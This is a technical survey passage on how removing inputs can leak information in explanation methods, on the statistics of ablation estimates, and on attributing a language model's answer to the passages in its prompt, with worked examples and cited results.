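Removing an input can itself convey information if the choice of what to remove depends on the answer. Imagine an image with two pixels, each black or white at random. It belongs to class A if the pixels match and to class B if they differ, so the colour of one pixel gives no information about the class. A program called a selector looks at the whole image, keeps the one pixel it considers important and blanks the other. A second program, the predictor, must then name the class. Suppose the selector keeps pixel 1 for class A and pixel 2 for class B:

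| Original image | Class | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Black, black | A | Black, blank |
| White, white | A | White, blank |
| Black, white | B | Blank, white |
| White, black | B | Blank, black |

The predictor can name the class every time by checking which pixel is blank. An investigator who sees the perfect score might conclude that a single pixel is enough to recognise the class, but someone who knew only that pixel's colour would be right half the time.

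*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) found that a published method, L2X, encodes the class in its choice of which inputs to keep. L2X trains a selector and a predictor together, and it recognised handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from one pixel per image. The paper proves that such training encourages this encoding. If the inputs determine the class, there are at least as many inputs as classes, and training penalises every extra input kept, then the best solution never keeps more than one input, because the selector can work out the class and keep a different position for each one. When the class is uncertain, different patterns of kept inputs can signal different probabilities. Retraining, as in ROAR, doesn't solve the problem because a new classifier can learn the code too.

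Their remedy, EVAL-X, trains a separate predictor on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing and uses it to evaluate the selections. Random gaps carry no information about the class, so this predictor cannot learn to infer the class from which parts are missing. In the two-pixel example it would score 50%.

Removing the pixels marked by an ordinary attribution method also leaves traces of the answer, even though the method wasn't trained together with a predictor. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) describes a task in which a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method marks the object. Removing the marked pixels leaves a gap on the same side, so a retrained classifier can still give the right answer, and ROAR gives the correct explanation a bad score.

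To measure the effect on real data, Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They applied eight attribution methods and recorded each image's mask, the pattern of removed and remaining pixels. Then they trained a network on the masks alone. The highest accuracy from any method's masks was almost 80%, compared with 85% for complete images. This helps explain why Song and colleagues found that the shape of the removed area had such a large effect on ROAR scores.

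Rong and colleagues separate the contributions with an identity from information theory. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *x*′ the image after something has filled the gaps. Then

*I*(*C*; *x*′) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

The left side is the information the filled image contains about the class, which determines how well a retrained classifier can do. The first term on the right is what the image adds when the mask is already known, and an evaluation should measure this term. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The last, called the mitigator, is what the mask would still add when the filled image is already known. It is large when the fill hides the mask well.

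In the two-pixel example with blanks, these terms give 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, all of it from the mask. If the selector instead fills the blank with black or white at random, the predictor can't distinguish the real pixel from the filled one. The terms then give 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so the mask no longer leaks information.

For photographs, Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gaps much harder to detect. An evaluation should rank attribution methods in much the same way whether it removes the most or the least important pixels first. The correlation between these two rankings was −0.01 with a constant fill and 0.61 with the new fill. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, so Rong and colleagues recommend skipping the retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%. However, consistent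 rankings can still be wrong, and averaging the neighbours restores some of the removed information when the gaps are small. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead avoids leakage through the mask by choosing masks without regard to the image or its class.

### Inputs that act as switches

A selector can also leave an important input out of an explanation by making its absence meaningful. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) proves this for inputs it calls switch features, which matter only through the range they fall in. In its example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20 °C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea otherwise, so temperature is important every day.

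The proof starts with a selector and predictor that work as intended, then changes the selector to drop the temperature on warm days and the predictor to treat a missing temperature as a sign of a warm day. The predictions stay just as good, because they depend only on which range the temperature falls in, but the pair uses one fewer input on warm days. Since training rewards using fewer inputs, the altered pair scores better than the intended one. If 60% of days are warm, the pair can leave temperature out of 60% of its explanations. In general, the share of explanations that can omit the input is at least the probability of its most common range.

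In their experiments, the switch was a normally distributed input that mattered only through its sign, so the theorem gives a share of 50%. INVASE, another method that trains a selector and predictor together, identified the switch as important in about 51% of cases, and L2X did in about 58%. REAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, trains its predictor first, on inputs with random gaps, and identified the switch every time. The theorem shows only that a solution with this error rate exists, and training can find worse ones. In single runs with a correlation of 0.1 between the inputs, INVASE identified the switch only 6% of the time on average.

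Ellinson and colleagues' own method, Hide&Seek, replaces removed values with random draws from the data, so the predictor has no fixed value to recognise. It almost always found the switch, even with strongly correlated inputs. They also argue that leakage is theoretically impossible if the replacements come from the conditional distribution given the kept inputs, because the result then looks like real data. This argument assumes that the set of kept inputs is fixed, but a selector chooses it after seeing the values.

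In the two-pixel example, suppose the selector always keeps the white pixel for class B and keeps either pixel at random for class A. In both cases, it fills the other pixel with black or white at random. Because the pixels are independent, this fill is an exact draw from the conditional distribution. Yet an image with two black pixels can now only belong to class A, and one with two white pixels is twice as likely to belong to class B as to class A. A predictor that learns this will be right 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

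This leak comes from the choice of which true values to show. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that many popular attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, can leak information this way. These methods score the inputs for a particular class. If an investigator computes the scores for the true class, evidence against that class gets low scores and is removed when only the top inputs are kept. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital discharge note contains the phrase "denies chest pain". The complete note might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but without the word "denies" the chance may appear to be 80%.

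They prove that a selection made with knowledge of the true class can predict that class better than the complete input does. On average, a method that doesn't depend on the class can't do this. An editor who waits until after the vote and gives the forecaster only the articles that pointed the right way would create the same problem, even if every article was written beforehand. Computing the scores for the class the model predicts avoids using the true answer, but can still make the prediction look more certain than it should. They recommend methods that account for how removing inputs changes the probabilities of all the classes.

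### Sources that state the answer

Sometimes a source contains the answer, so nothing needs to be inferred. A forecaster predicting a vote will do very well if she receives an article published after it, and much worse if the article is removed, but that drop in accuracy doesn't measure the value of news for forecasting.

Researchers who study explanations have a similar problem. A model answers a question and explains its answer, and an observer, called a simulator, tries to predict the answer with and without the explanation. If the explanation improves the prediction, it seems to help people understand the model. But an explanation that merely repeats the answer would also pass this test.

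Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, try to correct for this. Their simulator is a language model, T5, which they train with the question or the explanation sometimes missing so that it can predict from either. For each case they check whether it can predict the answer from the explanation alone, and if so they classify the explanation as leaking. They then calculate

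LAS₀ = average of (correct with question and explanation − correct with question alone) over the non-leaking cases

LAS₁ = the same average over the leaking cases

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

where "correct" is 1 if the simulator predicts the answer and 0 if it does not. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. Among these, the explanation raises accuracy by 30 percentage points, and among the other ten it lowers accuracy by 10. The ordinary gain is 26 points, but the LAS is (30 − 10)/2 = 10, because both groups count equally.

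They applied the measure to human explanations and to four ways of generating explanations with T5. One dataset, CommonsenseQA, has multiple-choice questions about everyday life:

| Source of the explanations | Simulator accuracy | LAS, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90.1% | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| One model explains its own answer | 92.3% | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| One model answers, and explains without using its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 ± 3.6 |
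| A separate model explains every possible answer, before a classifier chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 ± 3.4 |
| A separate model writes one explanation, before a classifier answers | 82.2% | 3.8 ± 1.8 |

The model that explained its own answer gave the highest simulator accuracy, but its LAS was indistinguishable from zero. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked explanations that seem to help mainly by giving away the answer. Hase and colleagues point out that leaking is not a fault in itself. A good explanation often implies its conclusion, and by their estimate, leaking occurs in about 85% of the human explanations for CommonsenseQA and about 97% of those for SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

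However, the formula doesn't fully remove the leak, because in the leaking group it still compares having an explanation that gives the answer away with having none. So a model that always wrote "the answer is B" when its answer was B would get a positive LAS₁ unless the simulator could already guess every answer from the question. The formula also gives the two groups equal weight, so the 3% of human explanations for SNLI that don't leak determine half of the score.

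The classification of cases is imperfect too. Three of the researchers took the simulator's place for 600 cases. They could predict the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classified as non-leaking. Their LAS for individual cases correlated at only 0.29 with the automatic scores. Crowd workers who rated the quality of explanations gave higher ratings to leaking ones, and LAS did not correlate well with their ratings, so asking people to rate explanations does not solve the problem.

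Later work changes the question the simulator must answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses counterfactual simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps the simulator predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question. An explanation that only repeats the original answer helps little with those predictions.

### Testing for leakage

The most direct check for proxies is to train a model to predict the removed source from everything that remains, as Gichoya and colleagues did for race. If the model succeeds, the information is still there, though the original predictor may not use it. If the model fails, it may just be too weak. Gichoya and colleagues mention that Jabbour's group obtained an AUC of only 0.66 with 1,296 chest X-rays, and they suspect that its training method was partly to blame. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. A forecaster's remaining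 sources may reveal almost nothing about the four hundred articles she has lost except whether the governing coalition still has a majority, which could be the only part that mattered.

To test whether the mask itself reveals the class, a researcher can train a model on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did. A high score means that the mask could leak the class, but it does no harm if the fill hides the mask from the predictor. A score no better than guessing doesn't rule out a leak through the choice of which values to keep. In the last version of the two-pixel example, the selector keeps each pixel equally often for both classes, so the mask reveals nothing, but the predictor still beats chance. EVAL-X can also miss such leaks, because a predictor trained on inputs with random gaps will still count "chest pain" as a bad sign when an explanation has left out "denies".

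Partial-input baselines test whether a predictor can do well without the information that a task is supposed to require. On SNLI, one can train a model on only the hypothesis, the sentence to be judged, and withhold the premise, the sentence to judge it against. If the task requires the premise, this model should do no better than always guessing the most common label. If it does better, the wording of the hypotheses predicts some of the labels, for example because the people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "nobody". Removing the premise would then lower accuracy less than if the hypotheses contained no such clues. Hase and colleagues use the same idea when they run their simulator on the question alone and on the explanation alone.

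A partial-input baseline measures how well the inputs it keeps predict the label on their own, so it misses leaks that require a combination of inputs, such as an exclusive-or of a word in the premise and a word in the hypothesis. A high score doesn't prove that the dataset is flawed, because some hypotheses are false whatever the premise. Even if a hypothesis-only model finds a shortcut, a model given both sentences may not use it.

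In the last test, the investigator replaces the source with a placebo, the same kind of source from another case. The forecaster gets a full page of news about a different bill, with the names changed. If this page improves her forecasts as much as the real one does, the benefit came from having any news at all, or from what news about bills has in common, and not from the facts about the bill she is forecasting. A placebo also avoids the conspicuous gap of an empty page.

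But a placebo can do harm that an empty page would not. If the forecaster believes the irrelevant news, the comparison exaggerates the value of the real articles, just as shuffling doubled the error in the linear example. Or she may notice that the news doesn't fit the market price and ignore it. A placebo can also reveal the answer if it reports that its own bill passed and the bill being forecast passed too. An investigator can check for this by comparing placebos from bills with the same outcome to placebos from bills with the opposite outcome. None of this deals with proxies, since the market price still reflects the real news whichever page she reads.

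## How precise is an ablation estimate?

The earlier tables gave the forecaster's Brier scores as exact figures. In practice, an investigator has to estimate them from a limited number of bills, and a different set would give different scores. An ablation result is the difference between two such estimates, and it is often smaller than the noise in it.

For each case *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the loss without the source minus the loss with it. The estimated removal cost is the average of *d*ᵢ over the *n* cases. Its standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value, is

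SE = *s*/√*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Suppose an AI forecaster answers 500 questions twice, once with the news and once without, and the differences in Brier score have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15/√500, or about 0.007, so the interval extends 0.013 each way. If the true removal cost is 0.003, a test at the usual 5% level will detect it only about 7% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take

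*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.003² ≈ 19,600 questions

Even if removing a source worsened the score by 0.010, as removing the news did in the earlier table, the difference would be statistically significant only about a third of the time with 500 questions.

### Why pairing helps

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the differences case by case because

Var(without − with) = Var(without) + Var(with) − 2 Cov(without, with)

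Some questions are hard whatever the forecaster reads. Their difficulty raises the loss in both conditions, so it cancels in the difference. If the Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 in each condition, the standard deviation of 0.15 for the differences in the example implies a correlation of 0.82 between the two conditions' scores. An investigator who used a different set of 500 questions for each condition would get a standard error of 0.016 instead of 0.007, and would need 5.6 times as many questions per condition to bring it down to 0.007.

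Pairing requires a record of which outcome belongs to which case. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept 5,000 outcomes per condition but did not link them across conditions, so it could not use the paired tests that it describes as stronger.

The figure of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when there are few cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on it are usually much too narrow below a few hundred cases. For paired right-or-wrong scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends an interval by Bonett and Price that performed better in its tests.

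### Cases that come in groups

The formula *s*/√*n* also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten bills before the same parliament may all depend on whether the coalition survives, so news about the coalition helps or misleads the forecaster on all ten. If the 500 questions come in 50 groups of ten, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9, to about 0.013.

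Miller measured this factor for the scores of Anthropic's models and found that it was 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. An investigator can allow for such groups by resampling whole groups instead of single cases. *MuSeToM* (2026) did this for 2,415 test items that came from 221 stories. The 61 theorems of LaHue and colleagues came from 12 papers, so they may amount to far fewer than 61 independent tests.

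These standard errors describe how the result would vary with new cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Merrick makes the same distinction for ablations with random replacement values. One interval treats the dataset as fixed and covers only variation from the random draws, while the other also covers variation from the choice of cases. More draws can make the first interval as narrow as one likes, but it still doesn't measure how the result would vary with new cases.

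### Random draws and repeated answers

A single random draw can be badly unrepresentative. As a control for a component ablation, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed randomly chosen attention heads from the language model Pythia 1B. The score it tracked was 4% with nothing removed and 36% after the first random removal. Eight further draws averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%. In another model, OLMo 1B, the first draw was typical, but it took further draws to show that.

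Language models add noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. The standard error already accounts for this noise, because *s* includes it, but pairing cannot cancel it. Averaging several answers per question can reduce it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Ablations should benefit at least as much, because both conditions use the same model and the same questions tend to be hard in both.

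Running a model repeatedly on the same questions doesn't replace adding more questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found that accuracy on a 30-question mathematics test varied by up to 15% between runs. Averaging the runs would remove that variation, but the result would still depend on which 30 questions were in the test. Miller also warns against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the model under study and can make scores vary more between questions.

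When a language model scores the answers, the estimate also depends on which model is the judge. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that on a safety benchmark, differences among three judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Adding test cases doesn't reduce the variance between judges. In two of Messing's applications, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% too small. An ablation avoids part of this problem because a judge that scores both conditions too high by the same amount doesn't change the difference between them, but a judge that gives higher scores to answers that quote a document can still distort it.

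### Why one training run is weak evidence

In a refitted ablation, the two models differ in more than the missing source. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, and both depend on a number called the seed. One seed can give higher accuracy than another on many questions at once, and a standard error calculated over questions doesn't include that variation.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a paired test over cases between two runs of the same network design, trained with different seeds. The loss differed by 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.021. An investigator who had also removed a source in the second run would have credited that source with a significant effect.

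If *t* is the standard deviation of the average score between training runs, and each condition has *R* runs, then

SE² = *s*²/*n* + 2*t*²/*R*

Take *s* = 0.15 as before and *t* = 0.005:

| Questions | Runs per condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.0097 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.0071 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.0074 |

Running each condition five times improves precision almost as much as using a hundred times as many questions. With only one run per condition, the investigator can't estimate *t*.

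The size of seed variation depends on the task. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) built its ablation tables from single runs, then retrained one configuration with two more seeds. The standard deviation between seeds averaged 28% of the mean score across eight datasets, and the paper advises readers to treat small differences in its tables as ties. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the seed affected a 35-billion-parameter model more than any change to the data or training recipe. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), by contrast, the improvement was 15 to 40 times the standard deviation between seeds, so three runs were enough. Wang found that pairs of seeds produced significant differences more often than chance predicts on one benchmark and less often on another.

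A frozen ablation of one finished model avoids the problem, provided the conclusion is only about that model. For other designs, an investigator can run a null test that compares the predictor with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. If two versions with identical sources often differ "significantly", the analysis leaves out some of the noise.

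### Intervals for refitted ablations

LOCO, the best-known refitted ablation, trains on half of the cases and tests on the other half. For the average difference, *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* therefore uses the paired interval with *n*/2 in place of *n*. It suggests the median as a more stable alternative, with a sign test or Wilcoxon test. Either way, the interval treats the two trained models as fixed, so it shows whether those two models differ in accuracy on new cases. A different split or seed could change the result.

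In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) estimate the gap in accuracy between the best possible predictor with all the inputs and the best possible one without the source. This gap doesn't depend on particular trained models. To estimate it, they split the data into several parts, train on all but one, measure accuracy on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. The confidence interval for the gap is valid in large samples if the trained models approach the best possible ones fast enough. Small training errors have little effect because accuracy is at its maximum for the best predictor, so a small change in the predictions near that point hardly changes it.

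A test that treats the estimate divided by its standard error as normally distributed fails when the true contribution is zero, which is often the possibility an investigator wants to test. The best predictor then ignores the source, so removing the source doesn't change it. As the data grow, the two trained models converge on the same predictions, and the paired difference for each case shrinks toward zero. The estimate and its standard error also shrink, and what remains of them comes from training error rather than from averaging independent cases. Their ratio need not follow a normal distribution, so the test may produce far too many false positives or almost none, depending on the learning procedure.

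Williamson and colleagues fix this by giving up the pairing. They use one part of the data to estimate accuracy with all the inputs and a separate part to estimate accuracy without the source. Random variation between cases no longer cancels, so the difference keeps an ordinary standard error even when the source is useless (unless none of the inputs predicts anything). But the estimate is much less precise. With 250 questions for each condition and a standard deviation of 0.25, the forecaster's standard error would be 0.022, over three times the paired figure.

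Other remedies keep the pairing but widen the interval by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*. Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no interval that is valid at every true value and also as narrow as possible at zero. According to *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025), measures based on conditional replacement have the same problem.

### Testing many sources

An investigator who tests twenty useless sources at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Lei and colleagues used it in a simulation with 500 inputs, only five of which mattered. Their procedure selected 17 inputs, including all five. After correction for 17 tests, the intervals for those five were well above zero, and the intervals for the other twelve stayed around zero. Holm's method gives the same protection against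 false alarms and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/*m* for *m* tests, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. Without correction for multiple comparisons, 19% of the simulations produced at least one false positive, compared with 4% under a Bonferroni correction. Among six real models that answered 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 did afterwards.

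When an investigator ablates several sources, the estimates usually share one run with all the sources present. If that run's loss is low by chance, every source looks more valuable than it is. Repeating the shared run improves all the estimates with few extra runs. To rank two sources, the investigator can directly compare the loss with each one removed, because the shared run's loss cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

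Reporting only the largest effect introduces a bias even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose removing any one of ten sources has a true effect of zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.0067. The largest of the ten estimates will average about 0.010, which equals the true effect of removing the news in the earlier table. Reporting only significant results also biases the estimates. If the true effect is 0.003, an estimate must exceed 0.013 to be significantly positive, which is more than four times the true effect, and about one significant result in nine will have the wrong sign. Messing describes the same bias on leaderboards, where a developer can test several versions of a model and publish the best score. Measuring the source with the largest estimate again on new cases removes the bias.

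### Showing that a source adds almost nothing

If removing a source doesn't change performance significantly, the study may simply have been too small to detect the difference. To claim that a source adds almost nothing, an investigator should choose in advance the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin, and test whether the true difference lies within it. With the standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST), the investigator can conclude equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

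Suppose the forecaster's estimated removal cost is 0.001, with the usual standard error of 0.0067. The 90% interval runs from −0.010 to 0.012, so with a margin of 0.005 she can't claim equivalence. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of success would take

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.15² / 0.005² ≈ 7,700 questions

An editor who wants to cancel the news only needs to rule out a loss of accuracy, so a single one-sided test with about 5,600 questions is enough.

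In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found none with a margin declared in advance. Singh provides tables of the number of test items needed, but the formula behind them uses 0.84 where it should use 1.282. Using 0.84 is right for a single one-sided test, but it gives TOST only a 60% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. In one comparison, exactly one of two compressed versions was right on 17.7% of the problems. Singh calculates that a margin of 2 percentage points would require 2,730 problems there, but an 80% chance of showing equivalence would require about 3,780.

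The result of an equivalence test can depend heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* found 5 of 10 pairs of networks equivalent with a margin of 0.02 and all 10 with 0.03. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justified its margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale as about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin its data support and leaves readers to judge whether it is tight enough. For the forecaster, the tightest supported margin would be 0.012.

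A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares puzzles in English and Korean, found this for four models, with gaps of at most 4.8 points and a margin of 10. Even a precisely measured small drop in performance when a source is removed may only mean that other sources carry the same information.

A model's answers can change even when removing a source leaves its accuracy the same. Among 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models, for example, Singh found 145 with identical accuracy, and in 128 of those the two models were right on different questions.

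## How much of a language model's answer comes from the documents it was given?

An ablation estimate usually averages over many cases, but someone who asks a language model a question often wants to know about one answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "context attribution" for the problem of identifying which of those passages led to the answer. A context attribution method divides the supplied text into sources and scores each one by its importance to the answer.

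Importance here means how much a passage contributed to the answer, which differs from whether it supports the answer. Suppose a passage says that a committee will vote on a bill on 12 March, and the model misreads it and writes that the committee approved the bill that day. No passage supports this answer, but a measure of contribution should identify the misread passage. Models' own citations are usually judged by support.

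The simplest measure of contribution is the leave-one-out score. If *C* is the full set of passages, *Q* the question and *R* the answer that the model wrote, the score of passage *i* is

log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C* without *i*)

where *p* is the probability that the model writes exactly *R*. The answer stays fixed: the investigator calculates how likely the model would have been to write it from the shorter prompt. This is a frozen ablation that measures a change in the prediction and not in its accuracy, so a passage that misleads the model into a wrong answer gets a high score.

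Suppose the model receives three passages and must say when the committee approved the bill. Passages 1 and 2 both give the date as 12 March, and passage 3 lists the committee's members. The probabilities are invented:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "12 March" | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.98 | |
| Without passage 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Without passage 2 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
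| Without passage 3 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Without passages 1 and 2 | 0.02 | 3.89 |

The model got the date from passages 1 and 2, yet both score almost as low as the irrelevant passage 3. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that such redundancy is common in retrieval, because documents that answer the same query tend to overlap. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that prompts built from templates often repeat their instructions too.

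Tests of an attribution method can miss problems with duplicated evidence if the test questions were also selected by deletion. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure that masks each part of a page in turn to find the evidence for an answer, then discards ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68% of the questions whose evidence appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those whose evidence had a copy. An attribution method tested on the remaining questions would encounter fewer duplicates than in actual use.

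### Fewer calls to the model

Leave-one-out takes one run of the model for the full prompt and another for each source. For a long prompt, this can require far more computation than writing the answer did. ContextCite needs fewer runs because it deletes many sources at once:

1. Divide the context into sources, normally sentences.
2. Make random versions of the context in which each sentence has an even chance of being missing, and calculate the probability of the original answer for each version.
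3. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit and therefore suit a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero.
5. Use the weights as scores.

Setting most weights to zero makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. If *k* of *d* sentences matter, the number of versions should in theory need to grow only with *k* log *d*. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Attribution then takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, but the same runs can be used for every statement in the answer. With 32 versions, ContextCite did at least as well as leave-one-out and several methods that need less computation at finding sentences whose removal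 made the answer much less likely. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

ContextCite also handles a pair of duplicates better than leave-one-out does. About a quarter of the random versions omit both passage 1 and passage 2, and those versions show that the answer depends on them. If every combination appears equally often and we ignore LASSO's penalty, the two passages get weights of about 3.7 and 4.0, which in this case equal their Shapley values. But the linear model also predicts that removing passage 1 alone will lower the log-odds by 3.7, when the true fall is 0.4.

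More copies make this problem worse. If five passages give the date, only one version in 32 lacks all five, and there is a 36% chance that a set of 32 random versions includes none like that. The answer would then seem to depend on none of the five passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail when many sources repeat the same information, and they suggest testing its predictions on a few extra versions. With five copies, however, each of those extra versions would probably still contain at least one passage with the date, so the test would miss the failure.

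They describe two other ways that deletion can mislead. First, deleting one sentence can change what another means. In their example, one sentence says which city John lives in, the next says which city Charlie lives in, and a third mentions another city that "he" sometimes visits. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Second, a statement that follows from earlier parts of the answer may get no source. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the second sentence may get none because the model can calculate the age from the year it has just written.

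Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, approximate the leave-one-out score with a combination of shortcuts. A language model processes text in order, so deleting a passage doesn't affect the calculations for the text before it. The first shortcut reuses those calculations, which saves almost half of the work in theory and made the process about 1.6 times as fast in practice. The second scores whole paragraphs by deleting each in turn, keeps perhaps the two most important of ten, and then deletes single sentences from those two. The third calculates the scores with a smaller model from the same family, either to replace the large model's scores or to discard unimportant sources before the large model scores the rest.

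Together these shortcuts can make attribution more than 300 times as fast, so that it takes less time than generating the answer. Liu and colleagues tested them on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model's scores correlated at 0.88 with them. But a smaller model presumably stores fewer facts, so it may need a passage that the larger one doesn't.

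The paragraph shortcut assumes that the effect of deleting a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences separately. On HotpotQA, the two had a correlation of 0.97. The assumption would fail if a paragraph contained duplicates. In the committee example, deleting passages 1 and 2 together has an effect of 3.89, while the effects of deleting them separately add up to 0.03.

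How few calls could leave-one-out possibly need? Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give an algorithm with a guarantee and prove a limit on what any similar algorithm can achieve. They replace deletion with a dial *w*ᵢ for each source, which runs from 0 (present) to 1 (removed) and gradually reduces the attention that the model can give to that source. The log-probability of the answer is then a smooth function of the dials, and near the full prompt it can be written as a Taylor series. The algorithm has three stages:

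1. Calculate the gradient, which gives the first-order effect of every dial at once. A model's developers use the same calculation in training.
2. Turn all the dials together in random directions and record how the gradient changes. Combining these records gives an estimate of the higher-order effects for each source, along with an estimate of how uncertain it is.
3. Delete the sources with the most uncertain estimates one at a time and measure the effect directly.

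For *n* sources and an error of *ε*, the number of calls is at most proportional to

min(*n*, √log(1/*ε*) / *ε*)

with a 99% chance that every score is accurate. No algorithm that queries the model in the same way can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For long prompts the bound doesn't depend on *n*, so doubling the length of the context wouldn't require more calls, although each call would take longer.

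The guarantee holds only if the function is stable, which means that the higher-order terms of the series shrink very quickly. The constants are also large. With the settings used in the proof, an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence takes more than 75,000 calls, so deleting every source in turn would be cheaper for any prompt with fewer sources than that. (Proofs of this kind often use generous constants, and fewer calls may work in practice.)

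Liaw and colleagues tried the algorithm on a small language model with 12 pieces of text, one of which stated the answer. The higher-order terms did shrink over the four orders they measured. But they measured these terms only for the 11 irrelevant pieces, having already scored the piece with the answer by deleting it, so the test provides little evidence about stability when several passages matter. They call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that direct deletion may be faster at this size.

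Both AttriBoT and the sketching algorithm estimate the leave-one-out score. Even a perfect estimate would therefore give passages 1 and 2 scores near zero.

### Sentences, passages and documents

The choice of unit can change this result. If passages 1 and 2 belong to the same document, deleting the document lowers the log-probability by 3.89, although neither passage scores above 0.02 on its own. If they belong to different documents, deleting one whole document at a time doesn't help. Larger units also give less precise answers, since a high score for a forty-page report doesn't show which page mattered.

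ContextCite predicted the effects of random deletions less accurately when Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as sources instead of sentences. They suggest that an answer may depend on many separate words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces information through conversations with AI agents, found that the better unit depends on the attribution method. Sentences worked better for a method based on the model's attention weights, while single words worked better for AttnTrace, which repeatedly samples parts of the context. On one dataset, using words raised the share of true sources AttnTrace found by 0.28. Each comparison used only ten conversations.

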